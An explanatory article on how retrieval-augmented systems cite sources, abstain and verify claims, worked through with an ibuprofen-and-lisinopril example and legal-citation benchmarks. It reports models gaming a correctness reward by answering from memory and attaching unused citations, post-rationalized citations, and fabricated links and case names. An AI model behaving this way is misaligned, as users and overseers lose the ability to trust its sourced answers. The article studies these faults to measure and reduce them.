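A model might combine two sources into "Ibuprofen is usually safe for back pain in adults who take lisinopril" and cite both. Both sources are real and contributed words to the sentence, but neither covers taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of combining statements. We can't infer that Bob was born in New York from a text that says his mother was born there, but we can if the text says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

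**The answer drops a qualification.** A guideline may allow a drug "for up to three days if kidney function is normal", while the answer says only that the guideline allows it. Sometimes the system removes the qualification before the model reads anything. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) points out that cutting a statute into fixed-length pieces can separate a rule from its proviso, the clause that limits it. The paper's system for questions about Bangladeshi labour law stores each proviso with a link to its rule and follows the links when it searches.

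Retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats separately from conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. According to studies that Jeripity Venkata cites, models then tend to follow the passage that agrees with what they learned in training. That is reasonable if the training was right, but it can lead a model to follow outdated information over a new safety warning.

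### The highest faithfulness score went to a system with no documents

Bal and Puhan tested which retrieval method works best for medical questions, using 250 questions and 40,181 passages from PubMed and varying only that method. The small model GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and scored them from 0 to 1.

| Retrieval method | Relevance of passages | Needed information found | Faithfulness | Relevance of answer |
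|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Embedding search, then reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Deliberately varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No documents | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The model that was given no documents scored highest for faithfulness, because the scoring software, DeepEval, checked for claims that contradicted the documents. With no documents to contradict, nearly every claim passed.

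Suppose an answer makes four claims, of which the passages support two, contradict one and don't mention the last. The share of claims that are supported is 2/4, or 0.5. The share that are not contradicted is 3/4, or 0.75. The second score is higher because it also counts the claim the passages don't mention, which the model added from memory and which RAG is meant to keep out. An answer can therefore score high on the second measure even if it takes nothing from its sources.

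This also weakens Bal and Puhan's conclusion that their strict prompt suppressed hallucination. Faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 under every search method, but they didn't try a looser prompt, and their metric would have missed most unsupported additions. They acknowledge that a model may be lenient in judging its own answers, and they warn against reading a faithfulness score without the other scores. Readers who see a faithfulness score elsewhere should first check whether unsupported claims lower it.

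### Why rewarding right answers can make a model less faithful

Developers often improve search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The obvious reward is one point for a correct final answer. The *MedAgent-R1* experiments show how this reward can go wrong.

The team started with a fairly small version of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from examples to search medical sources and cite them. They then trained it further, rewarding only right answers. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that did not support them, also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. The team calls this share the fabrication rate, though the sources themselves were real.

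A model can often answer an exam question from memory and then write a justification that only looks sourced, which is easier than working through the evidence. Both approaches received the same score, so training favoured the easier one. The team confirmed this by replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, so the model had mostly been answering from memory and citing passages it had not relied on.

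Their remedy was a reward that pays for a right answer only if every claim has support:

R = right × gate + 0.2 × useful searches + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × searches used

- "Right" is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- A separate model estimates how probable it is that a cited passage implies the claim. If the estimate exceeds 0.7 for every claim, "faithfulness" is the average estimate and the gate is 1. If a single claim falls short, "faithfulness" is −0.5 and the gate is 0.
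- "Useful searches" is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
- "Searches used" is the number of searches as a share of the maximum. Without this penalty, the model could pile up passages until one of them happened to support each claim.

Suppose every search was useful and the model used 30% of its allowance. A right answer with an average faithfulness of 0.9 scores 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.03 = 1.62. A right answer with one unsupported claim scores 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.03 = −0.08. A wrong answer whose claims all have support scores 0.62, so the model gets a higher reward for that answer than for a right one with an unsupported claim.

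With this reward, the rate of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy held at 75.1%. Swapping in irrelevant passages now lowered accuracy by 17 points, so the model was relying on its documents. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the bonus for faithfulness, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%. GPT-4o, using the same search process without special training, reached 84.3% accuracy but left 8.8% of its claims unsupported. On a set of medical conversations, rewarding only right answers barely changed the safety score, while the gated reward raised it by a further 13.2 points.

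These are good results, but the team tested the full method only on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently. The check can also miss an omitted caveat. It shows that a cited passage supports a claim, but not that the model made the claim because of the passage.

### Deciding that the passages are not enough

If the retriever finds only pages about ibuprofen alone, a careful system should say that its sources don't cover taking it with lisinopril. To do that, it needs a way to detect this gap. Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it when a patient asks a question. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult test cases.

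Without added safeguards, models are poor at declining when they should. Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often when given documents. Of two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without them and 18.6% with them. Some of this drop is welcome because the documents contained answers to many of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

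Telling a model in the prompt to decline doesn't reliably make it do so. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on a passage whose correct answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, mixed with four passages that contained no answer. The models had been told to decline in such cases but failed to do so. The test was hard because the altered passage looks like good evidence. It would even count as sufficient under the definition of Joren and colleagues, so a source can be sufficient in their sense and still be wrong.

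Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient loses correct answers. Models in the same study answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient passages, by drawing on their training, guessing correctly or using partial information in the passages. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to combine whether the passages sufficed with the answering model's self-reported confidence. The system declined to answer when the combined score fell below a cut-off. Depending on the model and the data, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone.

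### Coverage against error

Where to put the cut-off is a choice about costs. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Suppose that a system faces 100 questions and can use any of three cut-offs, with these invented results:

| Policy | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
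| Decline when unsure | 70% | 63 | 7 | 10% | 17 |
| Answer only when nearly certain | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 42 |

The first step down in coverage prevents 13 errors and withholds 17 right answers. The second prevents only 5 more errors and withholds 25 more right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, assigns a penalty of 1 to each unnecessary refusal and k to each wrong answer. If k is 1, the three policies have total penalties of 20, 24 and 44, so the system should answer everything. If k is 3, the totals are 60, 38 and 48, and the middle policy is best. If k is 10, they are 200, 87 and 62, and the strictest policy is best. A needless refusal about ibuprofen means a call to a pharmacist, while a wrong "yes" could damage someone's kidneys, so k should be high. But a tool that mostly declines is of little use, and one commercial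 legal product that Magesh and colleagues tested left most questions without a complete answer.

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so the three policies score 80, 63 and 38 points. A refusal can never raise the score under that rule, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models guess. The first reward in the *MedAgent-R1* experiments had the same flaw because it gave no points for declining. Demir cites a study of twenty sets of questions in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at declining. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". The models often gave more right answers afterwards but still gave more false answers than refusals.

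### When the right legal authority is missing

Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case and states its holding (what that case decided). The test hides the holding and offers five candidates.

Legal research is harder than that, because the right authority may not be among the search results at all. Demir therefore removed the right holding from 1,670 items, put in a similarly worded holding from another case, and added a sixth option to every item saying that none of the five was correct. Six of the ten models were generative, the ordinary kind that writes text. The other four were decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026 and returns only a probability for each option. Six of the ten are shown here:

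| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but rejected about one in four correct holdings. Gemini arguably did better, because it made nearly as few wrong picks and rejected far fewer correct holdings. The advantage of a decision model is that a user can move the cut-off on its probabilities, as in the coverage example, which isn't possible with a generative model that returns one answer.

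Two models together produced fewer wrong citations than one. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. On the items set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while the share of right answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, the share of all items sent to review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% for Gemini alone to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost. If a wrong citation counts ten times as much as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

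Most of the generative models were inexpensive and ran at their lowest reasoning settings without search, so stronger systems may do better. The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. A lawyer may instead find a case that a later court overruled, or one from the wrong state, and a model that can tell two holdings apart won't necessarily detect either problem.

### Guarantees from conformal methods

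A confidence cut-off chosen by eye comes with no promise about errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a statistical technique called conformal prediction to supply one. Their method removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is true with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 99 test questions, it works like this:

1. The model answers all 99 questions. The system splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
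2. Annotators mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, the system finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below this value.

The reasoning behind step 4 is short. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th is therefore 90%, and in that case every false claim goes. In general, with n test questions and an accepted failure rate α, the system takes the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

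P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof holds regardless of how the model works or how good the scores are, but the system has to delete more claims when the scores are bad. On short biographies written by GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

Medical answers can lose more of their content. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. The original method had to delete nearly the whole answer to guarantee a 90% chance that no false claims remained, although almost all of it could stay if the guarantee was lowered to 63%. Across several sets of medical questions, the 90% level preserved an average of 24% of the claims, or 39% with a better score. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee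 because it contains no false claims. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, so a reply that ibuprofen relieves back pain would pass without any mention of lisinopril.

The promise also holds only on average, so a system can meet a 90% target overall while failing much more often on rare diseases. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were less reliable when the subject probably appeared rarely in the training data. They developed a version that sets the promised level separately for each question and reports it to the user, with calibration checks for groups such as medical specialties.

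The guarantee no longer holds when new questions or answers differ from those used to set the cut-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they planted plausible false claims in the answers. Adding similar claims to the data used to set the cut-off brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A hospital that changes its model or starts serving patients instead of doctors would therefore have to set the cut-off again with new data.

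"True" also has a limited meaning here. Mohri and Hashimoto define it as following from a reference text, so if that text is an outdated guideline, the guarantee covers outdated advice. Chen, Chen and colleagues assumed that the retriever had already found text sufficient to answer the question. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that "retrieval failure invalidates the evidence premise". Many researchers also use a verifier instead of experts to label the claims, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that systematic mistakes in those labels weaken the guarantee.

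Faria and colleagues applied a related method to their labour-law system, aiming to let through no more than 10% of bad claims on average. On 500 questions the measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided on its own which claims to accept. They assumed, without checking, that their calibration questions resembled those people would ask in practice.

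## Attaching citations to the answer

A patient who wants to check an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril needs to know which page to open for each sentence. Developers mainly provide that link by having the model cite sources as it writes, searching for sources once the answer is finished, or using software to tie parts of the answer to exact passages in the documents.

### Three ways to attach a source

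**The model writes the citation itself.** Bal and Puhan's prompt, for example, tells the model to cite each claim by document number. The model produces "[3]" as it produces any other text, because it is probable at that point. A program can easily confirm that document 3 exists, but nothing guarantees that the document supports the sentence or that every sentence gets a citation. A model that writes out a web address or case name instead of a number can also invent it, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*.

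**Some systems run a second search to find a source for a sentence they have already written.** The source exists, because the search returned it. But the search returns the closest match, which may not support the sentence, as with the page about ibuprofen and levothyroxine. If the sentence is false, the search may also find a page with the same mistake. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation can't reflect how the model reached its answer, because the answer came first. Some of these systems also rewrite sentences that the search fails to support.

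**Software links the answer to exact text.** Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature. A developer supplies PDFs or text files, and Anthropic's system splits them into sentences and passes them to Claude with the question. Claude marks its citations in a standard format as it writes. Software then turns each mark into a location in the document and copies the quotation from there. In one example, the answer "blue" comes with the sentence "The sky is blue." and its position, characters 20 to 36.

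Claude never retypes the text it quotes, so it can't misquote it, and Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a supplied document. This prevents a kind of error that lawyers have made in court filings. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a filing that quoted a passage on lawyers' duties from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case whose opinion does not contain the passage.

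The feature guarantees that a citation points to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the claim. Claude still chooses which sentence to cite, so it could attach a genuine quotation about levothyroxine to a claim about lisinopril. A one-sentence quotation can also leave out a warning in the next sentence. The feature doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation, either. Anthropic advises developers who use it to extract data to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the feature produced more complete and more accurate citations than prompting did. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed it because such systems are hard to build, but noted that developers still have to do most of the work of RAG, such as finding the relevant documents.

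### Scoring the citations in an ibuprofen answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer cites its sources:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself don't need support. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support the whole statement and no single citation does.

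Take three of the invented passages from the retrieval example:

- A: "Ibuprofen can relieve back pain, and adults should take it with or after food."
- B: "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and its common side effects include dizziness and a cough."
- C: "Ibuprofen is usually safe for back pain in adults who take levothyroxine for hypothyroidism."

Suppose that a system gives the patient this five-sentence answer:

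| Sentence | Cites | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can relieve back pain, and lisinopril lowers blood pressure. | A, B | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| Adults should take ibuprofen with or after food. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Common side effects of lisinopril include dizziness and a cough. | A, B | Yes, by B | 1 of 2 |
| Ibuprofen is usually safe for back pain in adults who take lisinopril. | C | No | 0 of 1 |
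| A few days of ibuprofen will not harm the kidneys. | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into a single score, F₁, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.63.

The fourth sentence, the one the patient needs, has no support. Deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80%, but the answer would no longer address the question. A system could also raise recall by citing far more pages than it needs, so precision matters too. Neither recall nor precision measures whether a statement is true.

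### Search engines in 2023 and chatbots in 2026

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

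| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The annotators rated YouChat the most useful, although it had the worst citations. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating. With only four systems this could be a coincidence, but Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. Bing Chat tended to copy or closely paraphrase the pages it cited, which makes a citation accurate but not necessarily relevant to the question. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

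Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied more recent systems. They collected donated chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, including nearly 49,000 exchanges in which the chatbot searched the web. They also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' questions to 2026 models from the same four companies. They split answers into claims and used another model to look for support, first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

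The citation right after a claim supported it for 30–46% of claims, depending on the system and the setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the answer didn't cite. A reader who opens the cited page for one of those claims may wrongly conclude that it has no source. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of the pages. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right after them. A missing source is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a claim is wrong.

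These results aren't comparable with those from 2023, although they look worse. Amani and colleagues counted claims instead of sentences, asked different questions and used small models as judges. They checked the models' judgements of whether sources supported claims against human annotators' on only 30 examples. The models agreed with the majority of the annotators 93% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 78% of the time.

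An answer can also lack citations because the chatbot never searched. GPT-5.3 ran searches for 140 of the 1,000 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health questions led to searches much less often than travel questions did.

Deep research systems run many searches and write long reports. On a 2025 benchmark that included them, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for a version of Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The benchmark assumed the cited pages existed.

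### Links to pages that may never have existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* tested about 221,000 links from systems that could search the web. A program tried to open each link. When a page failed to load, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If the archive had a copy, the paper counted the link as stale, meaning that the page had once existed. If it had none, the paper counted the link as fabricated.

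By this test, 3–13% of links were fabricated. That range comes from ten systems and only about 23,000 of the links. Five of the ten are shown here:

| System | Links | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
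| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had no stale links. The researchers think these models may have generated web addresses instead of copying them from search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this. Gemini's deep research system averaged 113 links per question, and the researchers suspect it blended the addresses of several real pages.

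Another 168,021 links came from three newer models answering questions written by experts. These were mostly records of what the search tools had found, and the study reports only the share that failed to open, which was 8.2%. For questions about healthcare and medicine it was 10.8%, one of the highest rates among 32 fields, perhaps because health organisations often move or remove pages as guidelines change. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 17.4%.

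The researchers call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as fabricated, which pushes the rates up. Results from Amani and colleagues suggest that this matters. They applied a similar test, but only to pages that returned a "not found" error. Among links that ChatGPT had taken straight from its search results, 2.0% counted as fabricated, compared with 1.0% of the links it had supplied from memory. A search engine has little reason to return pages that never existed, so many of the search-result links counted as fabricated probably led to real pages that were later lost. Lost pages may therefore explain most of a measured rate of 3%, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 13%.

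Dead links are fairly easy to fix, though a working link shows only that a page exists. The researchers gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because sites block automated visitors, but most of a sample of these led to working sites. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

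### Citing a source that did not produce the claim

A model can cite a page that exists and supports its claim without having relied on that page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The model generates an answer from memory, then searches for a document that seems to match.

In one example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model may produce "Berlin" from its training and cite the first document, and the result looks exactly like an answer taken from that document. It may also cite the nightlife document just because the word "Berlin" appears there.

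To test for this kind of word matching, they used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG. It answered questions that people had typed into Google, with five retrieved documents to draw on, and attached citations to short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers took a phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of another document without any context, and asked the question again. In 63–70% of cases the model repeated the phrase. In those cases, how often it cited the altered document depended on which document they had altered:

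- a random document: 12%
- a document that the model had judged relevant but not cited: 57%
- a document that it had cited for something else: 55%

The model evidently chose many citations by matching words. But the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes up to 57% of citations as lacking faithfulness. The experiment measured how often the model cited a document with a planted phrase, not what share of its ordinary citations are post-rationalized. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the right document and then cited the altered one.

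*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internals of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what makes a model cite. The researchers asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They chose cases in which the model followed its answer with an opening bracket, the start of a citation, when the document was relevant, and with a full stop when it wasn't.

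They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. Suppose this preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 when the researchers copy values from the relevant run into the irrelevant run. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copied values restore half of the difference.

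No single part of the model controlled the decision to cite the document. Early in the computation, the model seemed to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appeared in the document. Changing the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. This suggests that the model cites a document largely because the document mentions the same thing as the question, rather than because it supplied the answer.

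When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model they had identified to 1.2 times their normal strength, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. Reducing a set of these parts to 0.6 times their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The method helped much less with questions that required several documents, where the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time before amplification and 2.4% after. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that answering and citing rely on some of the same parts of the model. Larger models may work differently, but if they don't, they could cite a page that mentions both ibuprofen and lisinopril regardless of its advice about taking them together.

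### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

If a reader checks a single claim and the cited page supports it, it makes little difference how the citation got there. A lawyer who remembers a rule and then looks up a case for it has done nothing wrong, and a judge will ask only whether the case supports the point. A patient who opens the link and finds clear, current advice about taking the two drugs together has what they need.

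Whether a model took its advice from the source it cites matters more over many answers, most of which nobody checks. If the advice comes from a guideline, it will change when the guideline does. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice, and can often find an old page to cite for it. Accuracy scores can hide this problem, as they did when *MedAgent-R1* rewarded only correct answers.

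Looking for a source that agrees also produces one-sided evidence. A system that has already approved ibuprofen needs only one supporting page, and may miss a page with a warning about kidney risks. Its citation recall and precision could still both be 100%.

Wallat and colleagues argue that the problem is most serious in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and even checking whether they support an answer can be difficult. They suggest that developers test for it by changing the key fact in the cited document and asking the question again, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the model gives the same answer and still cites that document, it was not relying on the document's contents.

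## Checking the finished answer claim by claim

Some systems run a verifier on the answer before the user sees it. Verifiers built for medical claims include SourceCheckup and Med-V1. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each make one statement.
2. Find evidence for each claim, which may be the page it cites, the passages the system retrieved earlier or the results of a new search.
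3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the evidence.
4. Revise, delete or flag the claims that lack support.

The first step, splitting the answer into claims, matters because a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. But splitting can also introduce errors, for instance by separating a claim from its qualification. If the splitter drops a claim, no later step can check it. A tool for checking scientific manuscripts, described in *RefVerifier* (2026), found essentially every claim in its test but attributed only 86% of them correctly.

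In the third step, most verifiers test for entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Some verifiers are small models trained to give a probability for each of the three labels, and others are general language models given instructions. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells the model to use only the supplied evidence and to answer "Not Enough Evidence" if it doesn't settle the claim. It also tells the model to watch for numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

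### FActScore, an early measure

Min and colleagues turned this procedure into a score. For an answer y that makes |A| claims, and a reference source C,

f(y) = number of claims that C supports / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it doesn't decline. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every claim against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation didn't indicate that a sentence was accurate.

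To cut the cost, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They report that its score came within 2 points of the human score, but no single version of the checker did so for all three systems. An overall score can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. An accurate overall score is good enough for ranking models, but a patient needs the right verdict on a particular claim.

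The formula assumes that nobody disputes whether a source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally and that the reference source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well. But medical guidelines can contradict one another, and lawyers routinely dispute what a case supports.

### Three claims about ibuprofen

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient on lisinopril three things, and the verifier has two of the invented passages from the retrieval example:

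- A: "Ibuprofen can relieve back pain, and adults should take it with or after food."
- D: "NSAIDs can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys in patients on ACE inhibitors."

| Claim | Label | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can relieve back pain. | Supported by A | Keep |
| Ibuprofen cannot harm the kidneys of patients who take lisinopril. | Contradicted by D | Replace with the warning |
| Paracetamol is a safer choice for this patient. | Not addressed | Flag, delete or search again |

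The answer's FActScore is 1/3. As with citation recall, deleting the last two claims would raise the score to 100% without helping the patient. Replacing the second claim with the warning and deleting the third would also raise it to 100% and would give the patient a far more useful answer. However, the third claim may well be true, so deleting it could deprive the patient of good advice.

The second label depends on knowing that ibuprofen is an NSAID and lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which neither passage states. A verifier told to use no outside knowledge would have to label the claim "not addressed". A verifier that checked only the page the chatbot cited would give the same label if that page was A.

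### Independent sources and copies

Checking a claim against its cited source tests whether that source supports it. Cross-referencing means looking for other sources that bear on the claim, which can also provide evidence about whether the claim is true. That evidence is stronger if the sources reached their conclusions independently. If ten health websites copied the same leaflet, a mistake in the leaflet will appear on all ten.

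*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that follows this rule. It starts from even odds that a claim is true and adjusts them for each piece of evidence, counting evidence that shares an origin only once. If each source is four times as likely to back a true claim as a false one, one source raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent sources raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%, but three copies of one source leave them at 4 to 1. Copies are hard to spot because websites often don't say where their text came from. Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search and the weighing of several sources for their published test, so it doesn't show how well the checker combines evidence.

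A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because the same gap in its training can produce the same mistake twice. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reused 300 model-written summaries of what court cases had decided. The study that produced them had counted a summary as sound if it agreed with the model's second attempt, and 115 passed. The researchers then checked all 300 by hand on Westlaw and found only 42 were right, so at least 73 of the 115 that passed were wrong. Agreement between two different models is better evidence, but both may have learned the same error from the same pages.

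### How reliable current verifiers are

In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker, GauntletScore, on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. GauntletScore scored 79.51% and the best published checker at the time, Nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%, effectively a tie.

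GauntletScore combines three models from different companies, which the paper doesn't name. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the researchers also tested each model alone:

| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
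| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

In use, a checker's flags would be wrong more often than these rates suggest, because most claims in a decent answer are sound. If 10 claims out of 100 lacked support, decision model A would flag about 16, but only 7 of those flags would be right, and it would miss 3 unsupported claims. The frontier model would catch 8 of the 10 but would also flag 18 sound claims. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false flags lead people to ignore the checker, so their system accepts a contradiction only when two models agree. They sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

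The hardest errors to catch were single wrong details in otherwise correct summaries. A wrong dose in a summary of a drug trial would be an error of this kind. In long news articles with such summaries, decision model A caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims, and the combined system caught 33. Part of the gain came from reading each sentence separately.

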